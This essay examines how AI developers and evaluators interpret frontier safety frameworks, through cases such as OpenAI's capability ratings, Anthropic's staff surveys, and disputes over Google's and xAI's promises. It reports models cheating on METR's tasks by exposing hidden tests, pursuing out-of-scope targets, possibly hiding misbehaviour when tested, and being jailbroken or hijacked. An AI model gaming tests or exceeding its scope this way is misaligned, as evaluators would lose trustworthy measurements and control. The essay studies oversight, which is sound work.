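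| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | Automated tests and, where needed, deeper studies | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt until a standard exists | "Meaningful", "sufficiently minimize" |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Critical capability levels | Tests designed to give early warning | A safety case before public release | "If deemed necessary" |
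| EU Code, safety chapter | A model with systemic risk | The developer's evaluations and, for most new models, those of outsiders | The developer proceeds only if the risk is acceptable | "Acceptable", "adequate" |
| SB 53 (California) | Training compute and revenue | The company's conduct, compared with its framework | The company publishes and follows its framework | Mostly the company's own terms |
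| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar duties, with a more detailed framework | Mostly the company's own terms |

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's first rules were more specific than its current ones. Its 2023 policy named evaluations in advance, required new ones every three months and set a sixfold safety margin between current models and a dangerous level of ability. In October 2024 the company replaced the fixed evaluations with a requirement to argue that the model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests might miss new dangers or lead to too much caution, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

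Anthropic also admitted that it had not fully followed the first policy. For example, it finished one round of evaluations three days late because its staff were improving them, and in one field its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses made little difference to safety and concluded that it needed more flexible rules. The late evaluations are a plausible example of a rule that defeats its own purpose, but only Anthropic assessed the effect of its own lapses.

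Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments start with principles and make them more specific later. Anthropic's experience supports their reasoning, because the company wrote detailed rules before its methods had settled and later made them less specific. Anthropic still hopes that its recommendations for the industry will become more specific over time.

The February 2026 rewrite was a much bigger change. Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. Two weeks before the rewrite,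 Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged on its page of policy updates that ruling out that a model had crossed a threshold for automated AI research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The other reasons concerned the difficulty and consequences of keeping the promises. Governments had been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped, and it thought a company acting alone might be unable to provide the protections needed for more capable models. As an example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody can currently meet RAND's highest security standard. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Even a perfectly clear threshold would not have solved these problems, because it would only have made it more obvious when the company had to stop.

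Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The new policy drops this commitment, which people understood as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in narrower circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and it can't yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It would also delay if all its relevant competitors had strong protections and its own were weaker. It remains free to pause at other times. The company had also planned to require itself to protect the weights of more advanced models against the most capable states' ordinary operations, but this is now a recommendation to the industry.

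The company did not lower its existing protections, and it now also publishes Risk Reports and a list of safety goals. In the reports, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It calls the goals "not hard commitments".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund were at first mostly critical. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report disclosing such risks would cause much less alarm than a pause. They also worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports. In their view, Anthropic would largely be assessing itself, since it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

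Williams and Freund came to view the policy more favourably after studying it closely, partly because the old promise had never been unconditional. A footnote in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and a later version let it do so whenever a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had kept the promise and used this exception, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund think it is better for the company to admit that it would not have kept the promise.

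This is a good argument against keeping an empty promise, but it doesn't show that the replacement had to be so modest. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum number of safety staff, or to getting its board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability, neither of which would have depended on competitors. They also report that many people thought the old promise was binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them, so some now trust its new promises less.

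Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had argued in 2024 that developers should publish imperfect commitments early and revise them as they learned, instead of waiting for the science to mature. The history of Anthropic's policy partly supports him. By the company's account, the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous biology, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its publication. None of this would have happened so early if Anthropic had waited for unambiguous thresholds.

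However, Karnofsky's argument works best when companies revise a commitment because they have learned something, and outsiders often can't tell whether that is the reason. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its stronger safeguards to exclude sophisticated insiders, the same month it first put those safeguards into effect. The company explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may well be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it was first being applied. xAI's case looks worse. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds, which its Grok 4 model exceeded on cyber tests in July 2025, and the final version, published in August, left them out. Outsiders can trust a revision more if the company makes it before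 knowing which model will exceed the threshold.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure how much such documents commit a company to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored twelve developers on 65 criteria, most of which came from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

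Each score was 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A criterion received 25% if the framework addressed it partly and 50% if the framework addressed it moderately well. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best practice of any developer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are only partly due to a lack of known methods. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices would have scored 75% but the median company scored 20%.

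The researchers did not calculate a statistic such as Cohen's kappa to measure how far independent scorers would agree. One person first assessed three groups of criteria and another assessed governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained, which can correct mistakes but doesn't measure independent agreement. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree with their scores, and they published their reasons for all 780. Another team could therefore score a sample without looking at the originals and calculate the agreement.

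Small differences between companies mean little without that figure. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one score from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total (25 ÷ 65). Three such increases would bring OpenAI roughly level with Anthropic. The difference between 34% and 8% is much harder to explain this way.

A high score also shows only that a company has made a written promise. A company could score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything dangerous. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and one of the study's researchers led the work that supplied the criteria. Both are good reasons for someone else to repeat the scoring. Anthropic's score is for the policy it had before the 2026 rewrite.

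All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Organisations in older industries normally do this first. Under ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies and analyses the risks, compares them with the criteria and decides what to do about them. Most AI frameworks set no measurable limit and instead rely on words such as "acceptable".

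Suppose that Larkfield decided to accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model would contribute to a biological attack. It estimates that 200 people a year would try to use the model for this, that 1 in 200 of them would succeed if nothing stopped them, and that its safeguards fail to stop 1 person in 500. The expected number of attacks is

200 × 1/200 × 1/500 = 1/500 a year.

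That is 20 times the accepted risk, so the safeguards are not good enough, however the engineers define "robust". The first two figures are guesses, and Larkfield could not use ISO 31000 to determine whether 1 in 10,000 was the right limit. But people who disagreed with the decision could say which of the four numbers they thought was wrong.

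## Decisions that the written test did not settle

Larkfield's committee had a score just below its alert line and two biologists who were worried, but it had no rule for combining the score with the biologists' judgement. Real developers and evaluators have faced much the same problem since 2025, and some have published their reasoning.

The cases below were chosen because they were hard, so they can't show how often written rules are enough. Similarly, someone who read only supreme court judgments would think the law is nearly always unclear. The first case is an easy one, included for comparison.

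### A case that a rule settled

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company had to decide whether the agent had reached the "High" threshold for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework. In one test, the model had to break into a simulated network like that of a small online shop and steal sensitive data. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's document describing the model's tests and safeguards, reports that no model succeeded when given only the goal, or the goal and a rough plan. ChatGPT agent and two earlier models succeeded when OpenAI supplied part of the solution. On puzzles from hacking competitions, the agent did about as well as o3, an earlier model that was also below High.

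OpenAI found that the agent was below the threshold. This seems clearly right, because a model that can't get into a small shop's network without help is not going to automate attacks on well-defended networks.

Even the documents about hard cases contain easy findings. For example, OpenAI sets its High threshold for AI self-improvement at the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to its predecessor on one test of such work and slightly lower on another, so OpenAI ruled out that the model had reached the threshold. To estimate how often rules suffice, somebody would have to review every finding in every system card, including the many that nobody has disputed.

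### Precautionary ratings in biology

OpenAI found it much harder to rate ChatGPT agent in biology. The written criterion was whether the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and the evidence was mixed. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. On an unpublished set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, it did better than four in five of the PhD-level experts but worse than the experts' consensus.

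OpenAI also asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model without trained refusals. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it would be particularly useful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. An inexperienced person would still need practical skills, and the model's wrong details could waste months of even a semi-experienced person's work. Two virologists from SecureBio, who spent about ten hours attacking the model, were more worried. They found it could handle background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request, which made the path to harm clearer.

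The threshold refers to novices, and the seven specialists' findings about novices were, if anything, slightly reassuring. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it applied the safeguards for High capability. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to reach it.

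Small increases can add up unnoticed, which is a sensible reason to go further than the text requires. OpenAI also guards against this by using the tools of 2021 as a fixed point of comparison.

NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praises the decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution other developers should copy. OpenAI repeated the decision in almost the same words for its GPT-5 reasoning model in August 2025. By February 2026, the decision on one doubtful case had become a precedent, much like Lakatos's case law. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology because it had done so for the other models in the series.

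### Tests that can clear a model but not convict it

OpenAI had a more formal test for cyberattacks. The company defines High capability as removing the bottlenecks that stop attackers from operating at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It concluded from past incidents that severe harm had always required three skills: finding advanced weaknesses, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It matched a benchmark to each skill and set a threshold for each.

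According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), passing all three benchmarks is necessary for High capability but not sufficient. In symbols,

High → (passes 1 and passes 2 and passes 3).

A model that fails any of the three benchmarks is not High. Passing all three does not settle whether a model is High, because the benchmarks have no human defenders and a model could pass them but still fail against a real company.

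Earlier models had each failed at least one benchmark. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was not High, and later explained that the model lacked the necessary consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three benchmarks, and the written test could provide no further evidence. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on one benchmark and much higher on another. On the benchmark for consistency, which uses real weaknesses in web applications, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three of 102 attempts. Chance could easily produce that gap, and OpenAI called the two results comparable. On simulated networks, however, the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one 8.

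Outside evidence was less alarming. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them. Its success rate on Irregular's challenges in finding and exploiting weaknesses was 72%, slightly below its predecessor's 75%. OpenAI could have cited these results to justify keeping the model below High, so its judgement made the outcome stricter.

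Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits" High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI made only the weaker claim that it was treating the model as High. A precautionary rating is a decision about safeguards and does not establish what the model can do. Evaluators who use GPT-5.3-Codex as a confirmed example of High capability may set future thresholds in the wrong place.

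Once OpenAI had chosen the stricter category, it had to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Hired red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a safeguard on a whole set of forbidden requests. They found six that worked on every request in the set, or one for about every 230 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in about ten hours. That jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of requests that OpenAI had provided, when allowed up to 200 tries.

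OpenAI decided that the red-teamers' jailbreaks need not delay the release, because it had other safeguards and would patch the gaps. Its internal Safety Advisory Group found the protections sufficient. A rule against releasing a model with a known universal jailbreak would have delayed it. Such a rule might be too strict, since the company could still detect and ban people who used a jailbreak, but OpenAI had no numerical threshold to compare the results with.

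### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

Six months later OpenAI reached the top of its scale. A model has Critical capability in cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in its unreleased Astra model. It based this conclusion on a few days of preliminary tests and on experts' assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for dangerous actions whenever Astra was used as an agent.

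On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced the doubtful finding with a definite one. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data. It therefore built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test.

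Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found a way to take over a computer when the browser opened a file, and a way for an ordinary user of the operating system to gain full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the threshold.

The expert tests that OpenAI described cover one browser and one operating system, but the first condition refers to "many" systems. A company that wanted to avoid meeting the condition could have argued that two are not many. OpenAI instead read the evidence as meeting it. The experts' work was essential because even a perfect benchmark score had left room for doubt.

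OpenAI again relied on its own judgement in responding to the finding. It had delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks, and it restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the safeguards as a whole were sufficient. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the verdict, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). When OpenAI first announced its doubts, the framework contained no standard for Critical safeguards, so outsiders could not compare these figures with a standard written in advance.

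### Staff surveys at Anthropic

In late 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.5 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Its main written test was a set of research tasks on which a score below 0.6 would rule out that ability. A higher score would call for closer scrutiny but would not prove that the model had the ability. Anthropic reported a score of 0.604.

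To look more closely, Anthropic had 18 technical employees, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of its programming tool Claude Code, each spend more than two hours trying the model on their own work. It then asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher, and how much more productive it made them. Anthropic would treat the threshold as ruled out if fewer than half answered yes to the first question and the median estimate of productivity was below three times normal.

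None of the participants thought that Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold, although two, with significant reservations, described it as close to a complete replacement. The participants' median estimate was that their productivity had doubled. One internal team reported on the tests and another criticised the report. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then made the final decision that the model had not crossed the threshold.

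Anthropic's survey would still have counted as a rule-out if eight of the 18 respondents had said that the model could replace a junior researcher. That limit was very generous, because most people would consider the question open if eight of a company's most experienced users believed this. None of the respondents did, so the limit did not affect the result.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 again roughly reached the thresholds that Anthropic had set for its benchmarks, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a new survey to rule out that the model could automate an entry-level research job. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could do so, even with near-future improvements to the software around it.

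Anthropic arrived at the figure of zero only after following up on some of the answers. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 at first chose an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five and later explained that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers would have prevented a rule-out, so nobody would have found out if some of the other 11 had also misunderstood the threshold.

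METR had a more serious objection to the answer options. The most reassuring option was that the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 30%, they would all have chosen that option, and Anthropic would have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though most people would not consider a 30% chance low enough to rule it out. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

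The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned the safety level it was meant to rule out, and the crucial question appeared under a label about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work in any case, because its earlier experiments with programmers had found such estimates unreliable.

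METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of such automation. Anthropic did not have that record of use when it decided to release the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, likewise thought that the release was correct but that the process behind it was breaking down.

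Anthropic had meanwhile made the disputed finding less important. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that the model was unlikely to do serious damage by pursuing goals of its own. The company had promised to write such a report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it prepared one for Opus 4.6. When the extra safeguard is practical, adopting it is often better than arguing about a borderline case. This works less well if crossing the threshold would mean stopping. Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under the old rules, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

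Anthropic has since changed its threshold, which can now be met if AI progress becomes twice as fast. This partly answers another of METR's criticisms, that AI could do all the programming, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. Progress might then become much faster without AI fully replacing anyone.

A survey of productivity can't show whether progress has doubled, however. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is 9-fold growth a year, threefold from computation and threefold from better algorithms. Suppose that researchers who are twice as productive improve algorithms twice as fast, but the supply of chips grows as before. Growth becomes

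3 × 3² = 27-fold a year.

Since 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5, progress is only one and a half times as fast. The median participant in the Opus 4.5 survey reported a doubling of productivity, which on these assumptions falls well short of the new threshold, although it sounds like the same thing.

### Help for well-resourced weapons programmes

Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold for biological weapons. One threshold in the policy that applied to Opus 4.5 was whether a model could raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. In a trial, experts who used Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical mistakes than those who used earlier models. They still made enough of these mistakes that their procedures would not have worked, so Anthropic found that the model was below the threshold, but said the finding was less clear than it would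 have liked. It knew little about what such programmes can already do, partly because governments restrict the information.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors, but judged that the model was below its threshold for novel weapons. Both statements can be true, because a model might save a state laboratory a year of work on a known weapon and contribute nothing to inventing a new one. But the judgement then depends heavily on the distinction between known and novel. If a laboratory uses a model to make a known pathogen slightly easier to spread, somebody has to decide whether the result is novel, and this can't be settled by testing the model further.

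### Three measurements of one model

METR usually summarises a model's ability in a single number, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

A time horizon estimate is often easy to interpret. In 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate was in line with the trend, and METR judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on the previous one.

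In June, METR (2026) explained that GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder to evaluate because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In some tasks, it submitted work containing code to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results with them counted as successes and with them discarded.

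| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the choice can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If the evaluators discard the cheating attempts, its rate is four out of seven, or 57%, and its horizon is longer than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer still. Without tasks much longer than a day, the evaluators then have to estimate how far beyond 16 hours the success rate would fall to half, and a small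 change in the rate can change that estimate greatly. Discarding attempts also leaves less data for the estimate. With cheating attempts discarded, the upper end of METR's interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

None of the three treatments is correct for every purpose. When a model steals the answer, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the work. METR's standard rule is strict, giving credit only for honest work, but it may be the least cautious choice for someone worried about danger because it produces the lowest estimate of ability. The ability to break into the testing software also matters in itself.

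METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This may well be right, but a trend is weak evidence that a particular model follows it, and finding models that don't is one of the main reasons to test new ones.

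Evaluators also had to interpret what the cheating indicated about the model's character. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported so much open misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would notice worse misbehaviour. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to hide it. A little over two months later, OpenAI reported such a change. In simulated tasks with tempting targets outside the assignment, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra was better aligned, meaning more inclined to behave as its developers intend. By METR's reasoning, a model that had become better at recognising tests could produce the same result. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in use, which is a sensible precaution because a score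 of zero is consistent with either explanation.

### Arguments about what a promise covers

Other decisions depended on whether a promise applied at all. After OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for its release, it had to decide whether it also needed safeguards against the model misbehaving inside the company. OpenAI wrote that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and could suggest that these safeguards were required. It said it had meant to require them only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal by itself for a long time.

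OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and said that it did not yet have evidence that the model had enough of it. The company therefore treated uncertainty in opposite ways in the same document. It added safeguards for the release because it could not rule out a danger, but did not consider them mandatory for internal use because it had no evidence that the danger was present. It monitored internal use of the model after the fact, and said that this would not have met the framework's standard.

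Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, found the original wording unambiguous. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety promises and has accused several of breaking them. Even if OpenAI is sincere about what it meant, it announced the narrower reading only when the broader one would have applied to a model it was about to release.

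Gallagher also describes a dispute with Google. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, and Gallagher compares this with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. The earlier version of Deep Think is a fairer comparison. Anthropic lists that version's score as 45.1%, so the update nearly doubled the score.

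An increase from 45% to 85% is "material" in any ordinary sense. Google could have replied that the word refers to performance on dangerous tasks. Instead, according to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had also carried out additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own evaluations. Gallagher suspects that the new Deep Think was already running on that model, which is plausible but unproven.

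If Google carried out the additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise, at least as Gallagher quotes it, because the quoted words require evaluations but not their publication. The complaint would then be that nobody outside the company could check. If Google relied only on tests of the older model, its decision is hard to reconcile with the phrase about performance.

A precise number does not prevent this kind of argument. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for programming. Nobody disputed what 50% meant, so xAI needed an exception to the rule. By Gallagher's account, it made one only after it had a model that failed the test. A limit on dishonesty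 is arguably more important for a programming model, because it can act on a computer as well as produce text.

### Stricter and laxer judgements

The table sorts the cases by what decided them. "Stricter" means that judgement led to more caution than another reasonable reading of the text and evidence would have required, and "laxer" means that it led to less. Neither term means that the decision was right or wrong.

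| Decision | What decided it | Effect of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, cyberattacks | The text | Hardly any |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | OpenAI went beyond the text | Stricter |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High rating | The text was silent about a model that passes every test | Stricter |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, use inside OpenAI | The reading of an unclear passage | Laxer |
| Astra, Critical rating | Experts went beyond the benchmarks, and OpenAI read "many" broadly | Stricter |
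| Opus 4.5 and 4.6, automated research | The text was silent above the 0.6 line, so Anthropic asked its staff | Laxer finding, but Anthropic promised the extra report anyway |
| Mythos 5, novel weapons | The reading of "novel" | Probably laxer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | METR went beyond its own scoring rule | Neither |
| Deep Think, new evaluations | The reading of the promise to re-evaluate | Laxer, if Google relied on the old tests |
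| Grok Code Fast 1, honesty | xAI made an exception to a clear text | Laxer |

OpenAI's stricter judgements were all about how dangerous a model might be, and in each case the company then released the model with safeguards it considered sufficient. Several of the laxer judgements avoided a duty that the developer would have found awkward to meet, such as proving that internal safeguards were adequate or holding back a model that was ready. This pattern is consistent with companies being willing to be cautious as long as they can still release the model, but that is only a suspicion, because there are so few cases and companies published most of the evidence themselves.

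OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra does not fit this pattern. The reported reason was that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's capability thresholds concern what a model can do, not how reliably it follows instructions, so crossing one could not have been the reason. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI gave up a release it wanted because of a fault for which its framework had no threshold.

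## Who interprets the standards

In most of these disputes, the company that wrote the standard also decided what it meant. xAI decided that its limit on dishonesty did not cover a programming model, and OpenAI decided that an ambiguous passage did not require extra safeguards inside the company. Somebody has to make such decisions, because no rule can fully specify how to apply it, but that could be someone outside the company.

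### What makes a reading authoritative

Hart used the scorer of a game to explain what it means to have the last word. The players can't replace the scorer's count with their own, so the scorer's ruling is final. But the scorer is still supposed to apply the scoring rule, and can get it wrong. If the score were whatever the scorer chose to announce, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". Larkfield's committee likewise had the last word on what counted as "meaningful" help, and could still have been mistaken.

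Whether a company must act on an interpreter's reading of a standard is a separate question from whether the reading should be trusted. Trust depends on the interpreter's competence in both the science and the text, access to the evidence, independence from whoever gains by the answer, and published reasons, which let other people find mistakes.

The table gives a rough assessment of the main interpreters on these five features. Apollo Research specialises in testing models for deception and, like METR, works inside companies only when they invite it. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with advice from a scientific panel of independent experts.

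| Interpreter | Competence | Access | Independence | Published reasons | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | High on its own models | Full | None | Summaries in system cards | Advises leadership, which may reject the advice |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | High on their own models | Full | None | Risk Reports, partly redacted | They decide for the company |
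| Google DeepMind's governance bodies | High on their own models | Full | None | Summaries | They must approve the safety case before some releases |
| METR | High on autonomy and AI research | Varies by agreement, up to months with internal data | Takes no payment from developers, but needs their cooperation | Reports, subject to redaction | None |
| Apollo Research | High on deception | At OpenAI, selected models and mostly pre-approved staff | Needs developers' cooperation | Reports, subject to its agreement | None |
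| Other embedded evaluators | Varies | Less than the promised "employee-like" access at OpenAI | Varies, and some have other business with the developer | Depends on the contract | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | High on several risks | By voluntary agreement | A government body, but needs developers' consent | Some results | None |
| EU AI Office | Can appoint outside experts | Can demand information and access to models | A public authority | Must give reasons for formal decisions | Fines and restrictions, subject to the EU's courts |
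| EU scientific panel | Chosen for expertise | Through the AI Office | Members must be independent of developers | Reasoned alerts to the AI Office | Can raise an alert but not impose a duty |

None of them has all five. The company bodies know the most and can act on what they know, but their members are judging their own employer. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found a model's safeguards insufficient, the company's leadership could release the model anyway, with a committee of the board overseeing the decision.

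The EU AI Office comes closest to being a full interpreter of the standards. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will still often depend on the developer to explain the evidence, as regulators usually do when the company employs most of the specialists.

The UK institute has strong technical staff but no legal power over a release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its work with the British and American government institutes as voluntary. Voluntary testing can still be useful. The American institute found two weaknesses in ChatGPT agent and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. It then combined the weaknesses with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. Finding a flaw like this requires skill and access but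 not legal power, because the company wants to fix it. Legal power matters more when a finding would delay a release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually see much less than a company's staff. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some now get only days with a model before release, down from weeks, and often share a single, limited connection to it with other testers. More time would not solve everything. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception can't rely only on a model's answers, because the model may recognise the test.

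Embedding evaluators inside the company is one remedy. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to do this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access" too. Six days after Altman's promise, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). In short, it asks for five things:

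1. Evaluators control what they write. No frontier AI company owns them, does other significant business with them or pays them according to their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the board. Companies may redact only to protect certain interests, such as security and privacy, and only through a process with a time limit.
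4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, through lawsuits or otherwise, and evaluators can count on their funding.
5. Evaluators get the access of a highly privileged employee, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Anthropic's first embedded partner, the consulting firm Accenture, arguably fails the first condition. NPR reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. An interpreter would still have to decide whether that business is "significant."

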